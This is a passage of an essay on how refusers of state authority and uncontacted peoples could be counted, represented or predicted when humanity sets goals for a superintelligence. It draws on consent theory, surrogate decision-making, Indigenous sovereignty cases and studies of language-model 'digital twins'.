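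They also worry about the legal effect of voting. *Behavioral Evidence of Indian Rejection of American Citizenship* cites a writer named Kanentiio, who argues that a country's citizens cannot have a treaty with their own government. He concludes that Indians who vote have chosen to act as Americans and have given up their claim to a separate status. He expects an American court to rule that way eventually.

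### When people are counted against their will

In 1924 the United States granted citizenship to all Indians who were not already citizens. The original bill would have offered citizenship to those who applied, but the Senate replaced the offer with a blanket grant. Heath (2018) writes in *The Citizenship Act of 1924* that nobody consulted the people concerned. Heath is the Onondaga Nation's lawyer, but he quotes Homer Snyder, the congressman who introduced the bill, who told a House committee that the New York Indians were "very much opposed to this" and that he would take the responsibility.

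The Onondaga chiefs wrote to President Coolidge on 30 December 1924 to protest, and the next year they sent Chief Jesse Lyons to Washington with wampum belts that recorded their treaties. Heath writes that accepting American citizenship would be "treason to their own Nations". Citizenship did not secure the right to vote. Some states kept barring Indians from the polls for decades, although by 1940 the federal government claimed the power to draft them.

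The Onondaga refuse to be counted in the census. Onondaga Nation's *The Onondaga and the Census* (2009) says that when census officials arrive every ten years, the Onondaga explain that no United States citizens live there, and the officials "are grateful for the lesson and then move on."

Statistics Canada's *Incompletely enumerated reserves and settlements* lists 63 places that the 2021 census did not fully count. It gives the reason as "permission not given" for 25 of them, including Kahnawà:ke. The count in the other 38 "could not be completed", often because of Covid restrictions or forest fires. The agency leaves all 63 out of its population tables but records why each is missing. Anyone gathering humanity's instructions to an AI could at least keep a similar record that distinguishes refusers from uncontacted peoples.

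Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts by counting every living human and treats inclusion as the considerate choice. Inclusion is considerate to people who are indifferent or whom officials forgot, but a person who refuses the authority of the process may regard being counted as an injury, much as the Onondaga did in 1924. Gabriel asked whether a vote on AI should represent individuals or states, and neither would suit the Haudenosaunee. A vote of individuals would treat them only as members of a world electorate, and in a vote of states, Canada and the United States would represent them. They might be willing, as nations, to make a treaty with the AI's makers, though this is a guess based on how they have dealt with others.

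Audra Simpson, an anthropologist from Kahnawà:ke, gives the fullest account of this kind of refusal. *Consent's Revenge* describes citizenship, voting and paying taxes as "games" that Mohawks decline to play because each would move them out of their own sovereignty and into Canada's or America's. Simpson distinguishes refusal from resistance. She argues that accounts of resistance let the state determine what matters and interpret everything people do as a move against it. Mohawks who refuse maintain an older political order, in small ways as well as large ones. They remind border guards and cashiers whose land it is, and put up with the longer waits and awkward conversations that follow.

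Simpson is also suspicious of contracts. A contract is supposed to be a free agreement between two parties who can step out of their circumstances, but many of the treaties that Indigenous nations signed were made under duress, and most gave up land. A more courteous invitation to help choose an AI's goals would not meet this objection, because the people sending it would still have set the terms. Simpson also practised refusal in her own work by declining to publish the inside story of her community's struggles. A refuser might likewise object to an AI predicting the answer she declined to give.

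### Does silence mean consent?

People sometimes consent by saying nothing. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks. The members have consented to the change, and they have to turn up on Tuesday.

Simmons, a political philosopher, calls this tacit consent. He thinks it can bind people as firmly as saying yes, but only under five conditions:

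1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy to do.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

The first three conditions ensure that silence does not result from a misunderstanding. To illustrate the other two, Simmons has the chairman ask anyone with an objection to signal it by cutting off an arm at the elbow. Requiring a perfect back handspring would also fail the fourth condition, even though it would injure nobody. But a member who stays silent only because the chairman makes them nervous has still consented.

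Uncontacted peoples fail the first condition because they don't know anyone is asking, so nothing they do or don't do can count as tacit consent to an AI. Refusers meet it because they know they are being asked, and a well-run global ballot with a published deadline could also meet the second and third conditions.

The fourth condition is harder to meet. If the only way to object is to vote no, people who object to voting must vote to say so. That may be a serious obstacle for an anarchist or a Jehovah's Witness. The organisers could fix this by accepting objections in another form, such as a letter, and the Onondaga have shown that refusers will write one.

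The fifth condition depends on what the AI would do to objectors. If it withheld medicine from them, their silence would mean very little. If it instead ignored their objections and did nothing to them, objecting would be safe but useless. None of the five conditions mentions this case, but Simmons's definition of consent seems to cover it. To consent, he writes, is to give someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act. If a superintelligence will go ahead whatever people reply, it does not depend on their permission, and their silence cannot give it the right to act.

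People do not consent to an AI by living where it operates. John Locke thought in the seventeenth century that people tacitly consent to a government by owning land in its territory, travelling on its roads, or just being there. Simmons replies that most people who do these things do not intend to consent to anything, and that if living somewhere were consent, every government would have it, including the worst tyranny. A superintelligence that acted everywhere would have the whole planet as its territory, so on Locke's test the Sentinelese would have consented to it by staying on their island.

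Some philosophers set looser conditions than Simmons and hold that a person can consent by inaction without meaning to, as long as others could reasonably expect her to know what she was agreeing to. By that standard, someone who forgot to reply might count as consenting, but refusers who have announced that they do not consent still don't. *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* agrees with Simmons that real cases of tacit consent to a government are unusual.

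Simmons also denies that voting is consent. He says the average voter goes to the polls with no thought of consenting to anything. If so, anarchists who stay at home to avoid consenting are mistaken about what a vote does. But Watner was complaining about how turnout looks, and he has a point there, because educated people do read votes as consent. Simmons cites the political theorist John Plamenatz, who claimed that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins it. In another book, Plamenatz held that citizens give a government "indirect consent" whether they vote or abstain, which leaves refusers no way to withhold it.

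A refuser's silence shows neither support for the proposal nor opposition to it. Alfred has said that he rejects Canada's claim on his vote, but that doesn't show which party's health policy he prefers. Refusers also aren't always silent, since some write to presidents or explain themselves to census officials. The makers of an AI would learn more about what refusers mean from these statements than from their absence from the count.

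### What the counting rule decides

Whoever counts the votes still has to decide how to treat refusals. In a hypothetical vote among 100 people on an instruction to a superintelligence, 48 say yes, 32 say no and 20 refuse to take part.

| Rule | Result | How the rule treats the 20 refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Passes with 60% | As if they were not there |
| Majority of all 100 people | Fails, three votes short of 51 | As if they had voted no |
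| Silence counts as consent | Passes, 68 to 32 | As if they had voted yes |
| Majority of votes cast, with at least half of all 100 people voting | Passes on a turnout of 80% | As missing from the turnout |

Everyone's views are the same in every row. Whoever chose the rule had already determined what refusing would mean, probably without thinking about refusers.

Counting only the votes cast, which is the usual choice and seems the most neutral, gives the same percentages as if the 20 refusers had split 12 to 8 in favour, like everybody else, though their views may well differ.

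The turnout rule, or quorum, can let opponents defeat a proposal by staying at home when they would lose by voting no. Suppose the 32 opponents realise that they are going to lose and don't vote. Only the 48 supporters vote, so turnout drops to 48% and the proposal fails. The refusers' absence made this possible, although they didn't intend it. If the refusers had handed in blank ballots that counted towards turnout, turnout would have been 68% and the proposal would have passed.

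A refuser who decides to vote after all can even help pass a proposal they oppose. Suppose two of the 20 think the proposal is so bad that they must vote against it, while the 32 opponents still stay home. Their two votes bring turnout to exactly 50%, which makes the vote valid, and the proposal passes by 48 to 2.

A quorum also makes refusers harder to recognise. The organisers see only that 52 people did not vote. Of these, 20 objected to the process and 32 stayed away to keep turnout below the quorum. The organisers can tell the two groups apart only by asking, and the 32 have a reason to claim that they acted on principle.

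The rule for counting refusers can change the result only when neither side has a majority of the whole group. If 60 of the 100 had said yes, the proposal would have passed under every rule in the table, and the opponents could not have stopped it by staying at home. But even with a clear majority, the 20 refusers are still subject to an instruction they did not want to help choose.

### The charge of free-riding

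Suppose the other 80 people instruct the AI to protect everybody from violence, and it does. The 20 refusers are then as safe as their neighbours, thanks to a process they reject. They seem to be taking the benefits of a shared project and leaving the work to others.

Simmons discusses the principle behind this complaint, which philosophers call fair play. If you join a game of baseball, you may have to accept the umpire's decisions even though you never agreed to, because the game works only if everyone accepts them. He thinks people who benefit from government might owe it something on similar grounds. But he insists that any such obligation would come from fairness or gratitude, and that calling it consent only causes confusion.

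The refusers answer that they never agreed to take part. *The Voluntaryist's Introduction to Dissenting Electorate* points out that people who don't vote get the same president and the same taxes as those who do. They cannot give back the protection they receive, and they object precisely to being subject to decisions without their consent. Sha’tekarón:iase Cross, a 24-year-old from Kahnawà:ke, told La Converse that voting in a Canadian election would be like a prisoner voting for his warden. We would not usually say that a prisoner owes the prison his cooperation because he eats its food.

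This answer works well against the charge of shirking. When the 20 stay out, each of the 80 voters has slightly more say, whereas a tax evader leaves other people with a bigger bill. Refusers also don't necessarily shirk their other duties. Jehovah's Witnesses obey the officials they would not vote for, and the Haudenosaunee consider themselves bound by their own treaty obligations.

It works less well when the proposal would hurt somebody else. If the 48 had voted for an instruction that harmed the 32, then 17 of the 20 refusers could have defeated it 49 to 48 by voting no. The 32 could fairly complain that the refusers had put their principles ahead of preventing that harm. The refusers' objection to being bound does not answer this complaint, because it concerns what others do to them, and the 32 are asking for help. Alfred concedes something similar when he makes an exception for a far-right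 candidate. If Simmons is right about voting, refusers could vote to defeat such a proposal without consenting to the process. But they would have to trust everyone else to see it that way, and Kanentiio does not expect the courts to.

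## Human representatives who speak for the absent

If uncontacted peoples cannot answer for themselves, somebody could answer for them. Hospitals rely on this every day for patients who cannot decide, and the argument for doing it here is short:

1. People whom a decision affects should count in it.
2. The collective instructions will affect uncontacted peoples, who will give no answer.
3. Someone else can know enough about what they want.
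4. That person's answer should therefore stand for theirs.

The someone else could be a predictive model, but the candidates considered here are people and institutions.

The first premise is the all-affected principle, so nobody needs to answer for the Tagaeri on matters that don't affect them. The second premise is not quite true, because people who spear intruders have given an answer about contact. A proxy would therefore answer only questions that affect these peoples and that their behaviour does not settle, such as whether to control the climate. Those are also the questions on which outsiders know least about their wishes.

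The conclusion does not follow even if the third premise is true. A woman may know exactly how her husband would vote, but the polling clerk will not let her vote for him. Someone could reasonably reply that the husband can come and vote himself, and that the rule should be looser for people who can't. But that reply adds the premise that a well-informed outsider may decide for people who never chose her if otherwise nobody would answer.

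### What they would choose and what would be good for them

A proxy also needs a standard to decide by, and medicine has two. Under substituted judgement, the proxy chooses what the absent person would choose; under the best-interests standard, the proxy chooses what is best for that person, whatever they would choose. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the usual order. Doctors first follow any advance directive, which is a set of instructions the patient left earlier. If there is none, a surrogate, usually the next of kin, uses substituted judgement. A surrogate who knows little about the patient's preferences falls back on best interests.

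The two standards give different answers when people would refuse something that would help them. Suppose influenza reaches a group of 50 people in the forest and would kill perhaps 20 of them. A superintelligence could save most of those 20 by putting a medicine in the group's stream, without anybody going near them, but the group would refuse it if asked, because they take nothing from outsiders. A proxy using substituted judgement would refuse the medicine and let those people die, while a proxy using best interests would accept it and have the whole group drink it against their wishes.

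A defender of substituted judgement might ask what the group would choose if it knew that the medicine worked. Knowing this could well change the answer of a group that thinks outsiders' medicine is poison, but it may make no difference to a group that wants to owe outsiders nothing. A proxy who keeps adding information until the imagined answer is yes is applying the best-interests standard without admitting it.

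Under the best-interests standard, a proxy has to decide what is best for the person represented. For a small child with no views about outsiders, that is probably whatever keeps the child alive. Courts often let adult Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion, but may order one for a young child against the parents' wishes. A proxy for uncontacted adults has to weigh years of life against independence, and will probably use her own values to do it. The missionaries who wanted to settle the Waorani presumably thought that settlement was good for them.

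If a proxy followed the order used in medicine (advance directive, then substituted judgement, then best interests), a people's long record of driving visitors away would be the nearest thing to an advance directive, and it would settle most questions about contact. On nearly everything else, the proxy would have too little evidence for substituted judgement. She would therefore usually rely on best interests, the standard under which her own values have the most influence.

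### How well relatives predict patients

Researchers have measured how accurately surrogates predict what patients would want in medical care. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a 2006 review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The studies used 151 imaginary scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, and over 90% of them involved treatment to keep the patient alive. Patients said which treatments they would want, and each surrogate separately predicted the patient's answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, whereas random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time.

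Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment with the patient beforehand did not improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates. These findings all come from hypothetical cases, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates making real decisions, under stress and in grief, may be even less accurate.

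Accuracy also depended on the scenario. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time about treatment if the patient were to develop dementia.

Nobody has run such a test on uncontacted peoples, because checking the predictions would mean asking them. Strangers would probably do worse than relatives, since the surrogates in these studies generally spoke the patient's language and many had known the patient for decades. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. They predicted that their partner would decide much as they would. That is a sensible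 way to guess when two people have chosen each other, but officials in Quito who guess this way about the Tagaeri will end up describing what they themselves would want.

The drop from 79% to 58% suggests that prediction gets harder as the imagined situation moves away from ordinary life. A superintelligence is further from life in the Yasuní forest than dementia is from old age in Ohio. Mistakes also add up, so a proxy who was right 68% of the time on each of five unrelated questions would get all five right only about 15% of the time.

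Some questions are easier. Almost everyone wants drinkable water, and a stranger can say so on the Tagaeri's behalf with little risk of error. The third premise is therefore plausible for basic needs but weak for most questions a superintelligence might ask.

### Who could do it

The four most likely candidates differ in what they know, what might bias them and who can correct them. The table gives general tendencies, and individuals will differ.

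| Candidate | Knowledge | Possible bias | Who can correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted relatives and neighbours | Language, customs, sometimes memories of life in isolation | Old feuds, competition for land, jobs with companies | Their own communities |
| State agencies | Patrols, flights over the forest, maps of movements | The state's income from the land | Ministers, courts, voters |
| Campaign groups | Reports from neighbours and officials | Donors, public commitment to one policy | Boards and donors |
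| Anthropologists | Related languages, history, comparable peoples | Careers that depend on access or on a theory | Universities, other scholars |

No uncontacted person appears in the last column.

Of the people who speak for isolated groups, their relatives know the most. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026) draws on interviews with 13 Waorani leaders and community members, who share a language and culture with the isolated Tagaeri and Taromenane. They described polluted rivers, dying animals and rashes after bathing near the oil wells. The organisation treats their account as a guide to what the isolated groups might be going through, and it is probably a good guide where rashes are concerned.

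It is a weaker guide to what the Tagaeri think of outsiders, because they split from other Waorani over that question. Violence broke out between the clans in 1993 and 2003, so some of the people who understand the Tagaeri best may be their enemies.

Campaigners have fewer old grudges, but they may care about isolation for reasons of their own. Iniciativa Amotocodie, a group that has defended isolated Ayoreo since 2002, also wants to preserve what their way of life means for the rest of humanity. A group with that aim might be slow to notice if some Ayoreo wanted to leave the forest. Anthropologists disagree with one another, as the dispute over Walker and Hill's plan for controlled contact showed, so whoever chose the anthropologist would often decide the answer too.

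### Brazil makes the state a guardian

State agencies have the most power to act on what they say. Brazil set up its Indian Protection Service in 1910 under Cândido Rondon, an army officer whose motto for it was "Die if necessary, but never kill." Rondon thought Indigenous people should develop at their own pace and would eventually join modern society. The Civil Code of 1916 turned this idea into law by classing Indigenous people as incapable of certain legal acts and putting them under guardianship until they had adapted to the rest of the country.

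After Rondon's death the service became corrupt, and in 1967 an official report accused its agents of massacring whole tribes. The government replaced the service with FUNAI. A 1973 law, the Indian Statute, kept the guardianship and assigned it to FUNAI. The law set a 1978 deadline for marking out all Indigenous land, but it also allowed mining there. It aimed to integrate Indigenous people as quickly as possible so that they and the Amazon would contribute to the economy.

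FUNAI and its wards soon had opposing interests. In the early 1970s its president approved a highway through the Amazon to the Peruvian frontier, and FUNAI then sent Sydney Possuelo and others to find the peoples living along the route and move them. A private guardian who let a friend build a road across his ward's land could expect to have to justify it to a judge, but FUNAI answered to the government that wanted the road.

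Brazil's 1988 Constitution recognised the right of Indigenous peoples to keep their own customs without pressure to assimilate. It also let them and their organisations go to court in their own name. The 1973 law was not repealed, but the constitution had removed the reason for guardianship, which was the assumption that Indigenous people could not speak for themselves until they had become like other Brazilians.

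Brazil's isolated peoples gained the same rights but cannot hire a lawyer, so they still depend on FUNAI, their chief protector. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro, who wanted more mining and farming on Indigenous land, put a police officer with strong ties to agribusiness in charge of the agency. The next year FUNAI authorised people to register and sell land in territories that the state had not finished recognising, which could have affected 237 reserves. After the presidency changed again in 2023, Joênia Wapichana, an Indigenous lawyer, took over. Elections in which isolated peoples took no part had changed the agency's direction twice in about four years.

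### Ecuador votes on Yasuní

On 20 August 2023 Ecuadorians voted on whether to leave the oil in Block 43 in the ground. The block lies in Yasuní National Park, just north of the zone reserved for the Tagaeri and Taromenane. Yasunidos, an environmental collective, had collected the signatures for the referendum and then fought the electoral authorities for about a decade to get it held. According to ABC Color's *Tribunal electoral de Ecuador rechaza demanda contra Yasunidos por referéndum petrolero* (2026), 58.91% voted to dismantle the wells. The block was then producing about 55,000 barrels a day, or 11% of the country's oil, and earning the state about $1.2 billion a year.

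Environmentalists and Waorani leaders argued for closing the block, but the isolated groups had chosen none of them. Voters could support closure to protect the climate or the jaguars without considering the Tagaeri. The electorate therefore followed its own wishes rather than acting as a proxy, and these happened to match what the isolated groups would probably have wanted. The vote excluded those groups, although its result favoured them. If nine in every hundred voters had switched sides, the same procedure would have approved the drilling with the same authority.

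The result has also proved hard to enforce. The Constitutional Court allowed one year for dismantling the wells, but the government adopted a five-year plan. Human Rights Watch found that the block produced an average of 1.2 million barrels a month in 2025, and that output was steady except for a dip in July after a landslide damaged pipelines. In its ruling on the Tagaeri and Taromenane, the Inter-American Court ordered Ecuador to put the drilling ban into effect. It also ordered Ecuador to set up a commission to track the groups' movements, but the September 2025 deadline passed without one.

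In August 2026, López's *Bloque 43-ITT* (2026) described the block as still closing, and a large group of Waorani marched in the town of Puyo to demand that the government close it faster. The following month, the campaign group Amazon Watch reported in *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) that little had changed.

Campaigners have also faced penalties for speaking for the absent. The electoral council sought fines of up to $35,000 and the loss of political rights for three Yasunidos activists over their part in the campaign. The electoral tribunal rejected that complaint. But Ecuadorinmediato's *YASunidos anuncia que llevará a instancias internacionales sanciones por consulta del Yasuní* (2026) reports that the tribunal imposed an $18,000 penalty on two of the collective's members, and that the Constitutional Court declined to hear their challenge.

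A superintelligence that carried out referendum results could have shut the wells on time. It would have done nothing about who got to vote.

### Representatives whom nobody elected

Most people who speak for isolated peoples, such as the Yasunidos campaigners, were not chosen by anyone. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, calls them informal political representatives. They speak or act for others without formal election or selection, and they become representatives when an audience treats them as such. Salkin gives the example of Booker T. Washington. In 1895 Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced him to a crowd in Atlanta as a representative of Black Americans, and Washington then offered concessions in their name. W. E. B. Du Bois complained that white Southerners were only too willing to take Washington at his word.

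Salkin argues in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021) that an audience can make someone a representative even if she does not want the role or does not know she has it. If an AI company asked a Waorani leader what the Tagaeri think and then acted on her answer, it would make her their representative. Townsend and Lupin note that people may keep treating someone as a spokesperson even after she protests that she isn't one.

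Salkin takes seriously the usual complaints that informal representatives may have no authority from the group, answer to nobody, get its wishes wrong, or make it sound unanimous when it isn't. She thinks they can still act permissibly if they meet two sets of duties. The first, "democracy within," requires them to consult the people they represent, welcome their criticism, be open about what they are doing, and train possible replacements so that the group doesn't depend on one person. The second, "justice without," requires them to use their position publicly against the injustices the group faces. When the two conflict, democracy within normally takes priority.

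Uncontacted peoples are a hard case for this account because most of "democracy within" requires contact. Salkin's partial solution for people who are out of reach is what she calls proxy consultation, in which the representative talks to those in touch with them or, failing that, to people who used to be in a similar situation. Joro Picanerai, who hid from ranchers' bulldozers until her Ayoreo group left the forest in 2004, would be an obvious person to ask.

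Criticism and openness have no such substitute, and Salkin accepts that representatives can be open only with people they can reach. But she argues that when one duty is impossible, another can become stronger. For example, someone who speaks for undocumented migrants in hiding has more reason to make it safe for them to complain afterwards. For uncontacted peoples, this would mean preferring reversible decisions and listening to anyone who later makes contact and objects.

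In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean to listeners, so a privileged person who speaks for a less privileged one can reinforce the inequality between them, even with good intentions. If an AI company published "the position of the Sentinelese" on climate control, readers would learn the company's view and might mistake it for the islanders' own.

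Alcoff advises people who want to speak for others to examine their motives, think about how their own position shapes what they say, accept responsibility for it, and consider the likely effects of their words. She does not conclude that everyone should keep quiet, because silence has effects too. If the environmentalists and the Waorani had said nothing about Yasuní, the oil company would still have made its case.

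The last of these tests favours a campaigner who tells loggers to keep out of a territory over somebody who fills in a ballot for the people living there. The campaigner claims to know very little about them, and they remain free to come out and disagree with her. The person who fills in the ballot claims to know a great deal, and others can then cite that ballot as evidence that the people there consented. Walker and Hill would object that keeping everyone out is also a decision, and that people may die as a result. They are right that this policy needs defending, but it doesn't require anyone to invent an opinion for the people inside.

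### Appointing a proxy for someone who refuses

The argument for proxies fails for refusers because they have already declined to take part. Taiaiake Alfred, for example, has publicly explained why he does not vote in Canadian elections. An official who voted on his behalf would be doing in his name what he has refused to do.

Substituted judgement does not let a proxy cast a vote on Alfred's behalf. She would have to submit what he would, and he would submit nothing. To get a vote, she would have to ask what he would choose if he were willing to take part, and a man willing to take part would have different principles. The best-interests standard would give her an answer, since one party might well do more for Kahnawà:ke than another. But Alfred can decide for himself, and in medicine, proxies use that standard only for patients who cannot.

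Much of the danger in speaking for uncontacted peoples is that the proxy will guess their wishes wrong. Refusers have a complaint even if the proxy guesses right, so better information would not resolve it. Homer Snyder understood in 1924 that the New York Indians did not want American citizenship, and he pressed ahead anyway.

Refusers might be harmed if nobody looks after their interests, but an official can do so without voting on their behalf. She could check whether a proposed instruction to a superintelligence would harm them and, if so, object in her own name, much as an ombudsman would.

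Refusers can also choose their own spokesman. The Onondaga sent Chief Jesse Lyons to Washington with their wampum belts, and he delivered their protest with an authority that a proxy appointed by outsiders lacks. The makers of an AI could receive an envoy like Lyons, but an envoy they appointed themselves would be working for them.

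## Predicting what the absent would say

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI itself would act as the proxy by predicting what each absent person would want, so nobody would need to appoint an official, a campaigner or a relative to speak for the Tagaeri.

Yudkowsky saw in 2004 that some people would be much harder to predict than others. In his example, Fred, the man who wanted the diamond, is now a hunter-gatherer from the Islets of Langerhans, where nobody has heard of AI. (The name is a joke. The real islets are clusters of cells in the pancreas.) The AI has to work out what Fred would want a friendly AI's code to look like.

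Fred has no answer now. To reach one, he would have to study several sciences, learn new skills, consider moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become cleverer. Even a crash course would take years. Chance events during those years would affect his beliefs, so different possible Freds would write different AIs. All of these Freds would have given up many of the Islets' beliefs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of his future selves.

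### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the answer is. If the best anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your wish has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You are muddled if you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain if you didn't get one.
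- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once somebody explained it. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At long distance, you would find it "blankly incomprehensible".

The easiest question for Fred is whether anyone should build an AI that turns the solar system into paperclips. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but somebody could explain in an afternoon that the machine would destroy the Islets and everyone on them. He would say no, as would every other possible Fred, so the distance is short and there is almost no spread or muddle.

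A harder question, not in Yudkowsky's essay, is whether an AI should stop the sea from rising. Fred would first have to learn that it is rising, that people far away caused this, and that a machine could prevent it. That is probably medium distance. He may also be muddled, because he might be equally furious with strangers who tampered with the sea and with strangers who could have saved his village and didn't. His answer would then depend on which came to matter more to him, so it has some spread too.

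Predicting what code Fred would write for the AI involves a long distance and an enormous spread. He would probably write a different program if a Jesuit taught him than if an economist did, and today's Fred could not understand either program.

### How far to take Fred

If the AI extrapolates Fred only a short way, he remains recognisably himself, but it learns only that he wants to live, needs clean water and does not want anyone to destroy his home. It could have guessed all of this without modelling him. If it extrapolates him a long way, it gets an answer to every question, but the answers come from a man Fred might disown.

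CEV has a further problem with uncontacted people. It includes people's influence on one another, so the imagined Fred spends years learning foreign ideas and arguing with foreigners. This simulates the contact that his people refused. The simulation exposes nobody to disease, but its answers come from a contacted Fred. If the real Fred cares about his people's separateness, the extrapolation may remove the preference he would have wanted it to count.

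A defender of CEV can reply that nearly everybody needs a long extrapolation. An accountant in London cannot write a friendly AI's code either. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle, and extrapolation is supposed to keep people from being stuck with such mistakes. If the AI extrapolated the accountant's views a long way but held Fred to his present opinions, it would be treating Fred as if he, unlike the accountant, could not learn.

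This is a fair point, and it rules out giving Fred a short extrapolation just because he is a hunter-gatherer. But the accountant already lives among the books and arguments that would change her mind, while Fred's people may have deliberately kept away from them.

Yudkowsky also replies that CEV tries to predict humanity as a whole rather than any single person. The AI might be unable to predict what Fred wants, yet be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposal. That could be enough for emergency first aid, the modest task he expected humanity to set. He also suggests that even crude guesses about individuals, from very little information, might be partly right.

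This works by making Fred unimportant. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the gap between 78% and 82% is 328 million people, more than 30,000 times the number of uncontacted people in the world.

His other reply is that where predictions diverge, CEV should leave options open and wait for people to decide. A young AI that meets too much spread and muddle should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. This would protect Fred well if his wishes were the only ones involved. But CEV measures the spread in what humanity wants. If Fred might or might not want the sea held back, but nearly everyone else firmly does, humanity's wish is clear and the AI goes ahead.

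### Ants and spaceships

Fred lacks knowledge rather than ability, so with education he could understand as much as anyone else. But some ideas may be beyond everyone's understanding. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve their interests, and tells the story through those humans' memoirs. The ants stand for humanity, and the humans for a superintelligence.

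If the AI sticks to short extrapolations, the result is roughly what happens in one memoir, where humans may take only actions that ants could recognise. The humans identify a fungus that is killing the colonies and steer infected ants away from the nest. But they may not use an antifungal, because it is too far beyond anything ants understand, and many colonies collapse.

In another, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. An engineer then builds the ant spaceships.

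Conitzer, a computer scientist, doubts that the Council's question means anything, because ants that could understand these possibilities would have to be different from real ants. The Council might give up on the question and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting on its own view of what is good for ants, much as a human proxy does when she falls back on best interests.

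It would be insulting to cast the Sentinelese as the ants in Conitzer's story and everybody else as the humans, since a Sentinelese child who grew up in Chennai could become a physicist. Compared with the superintelligence Conitzer has in mind, Fred and the accountant are both ants, so the story is a reason to distrust extrapolating anybody very far. Conitzer finds it somewhat plausible that people could keep learning through language and culture, perhaps with help from AI, until they understand whatever the superintelligence does. But he sees no grounds for confidence, since physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century.

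### How well machines predict people's answers

Researchers have tested how well current AI predicts the answers of people who can be asked, though nobody can yet test how well a superintelligence would predict Fred's. The simplest method is to describe someone to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and have it answer a survey as that person would. A more ambitious version, called a digital twin, also uses the person's interviews or earlier answers.

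Early twins looked impressive. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a project whose twins, built from interviews, scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, an American questionnaire. A score of 1 would mean the twin matched a person's answers as closely as that person did when asked the same questions again. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.74. The twins scored just 0.66 on economic games.

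Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the data from that project are not public, and that outsiders cannot tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. They ran a much broader test, using twins based on Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and background. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, gave the twins the same questions, and compared each person with their twin.

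| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A language model with no facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the accuracy is 0.833. Correlation shows whether the twins differ from one another as the people do, with 1 as a perfect match. The 500 answers improved the correlation, but it was still weak. They raised accuracy by only 0.014 compared with knowing nothing about the person, and did not raise it significantly compared with knowing 14 demographic facts.

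The twins were not much better at predicting averages. Peng and colleagues calculated that the twins' average estimated the human average with about as much error as the average answer of ten real people. A visitor who could safely talk to ten Sentinelese might learn as much about the islanders' average opinion as from a full set of twins.

The twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Refusers are often not moderate in either. The twins' answers were more favorable to technology than those of the people they simulated, which is a problem if twins are used to find out what people want from AI. Their answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rated online targeting as less intrusive on privacy. The twins were relatively good at predicting which people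 liked technology more than others, but that does not correct the bias in the average answer.

Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that most studies have used only a small fraction of the techniques that could improve accuracy. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) is more pessimistic, because models failed to react as people do when a small change to a question altered its meaning. A superintelligence would presumably do much better with the same 500 answers, but it would still need some answers to start from.

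### Peoples the models know little about

Americans are easy for language models to predict because the models learn from a great deal of American text. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models' survey answers on a map of the world's values. When researchers asked the models to answer as a "typical person", the answers landed in the Catholic European zone. When they named a country, the answers fell short of that country's real position. The answers also varied much less than real people's.

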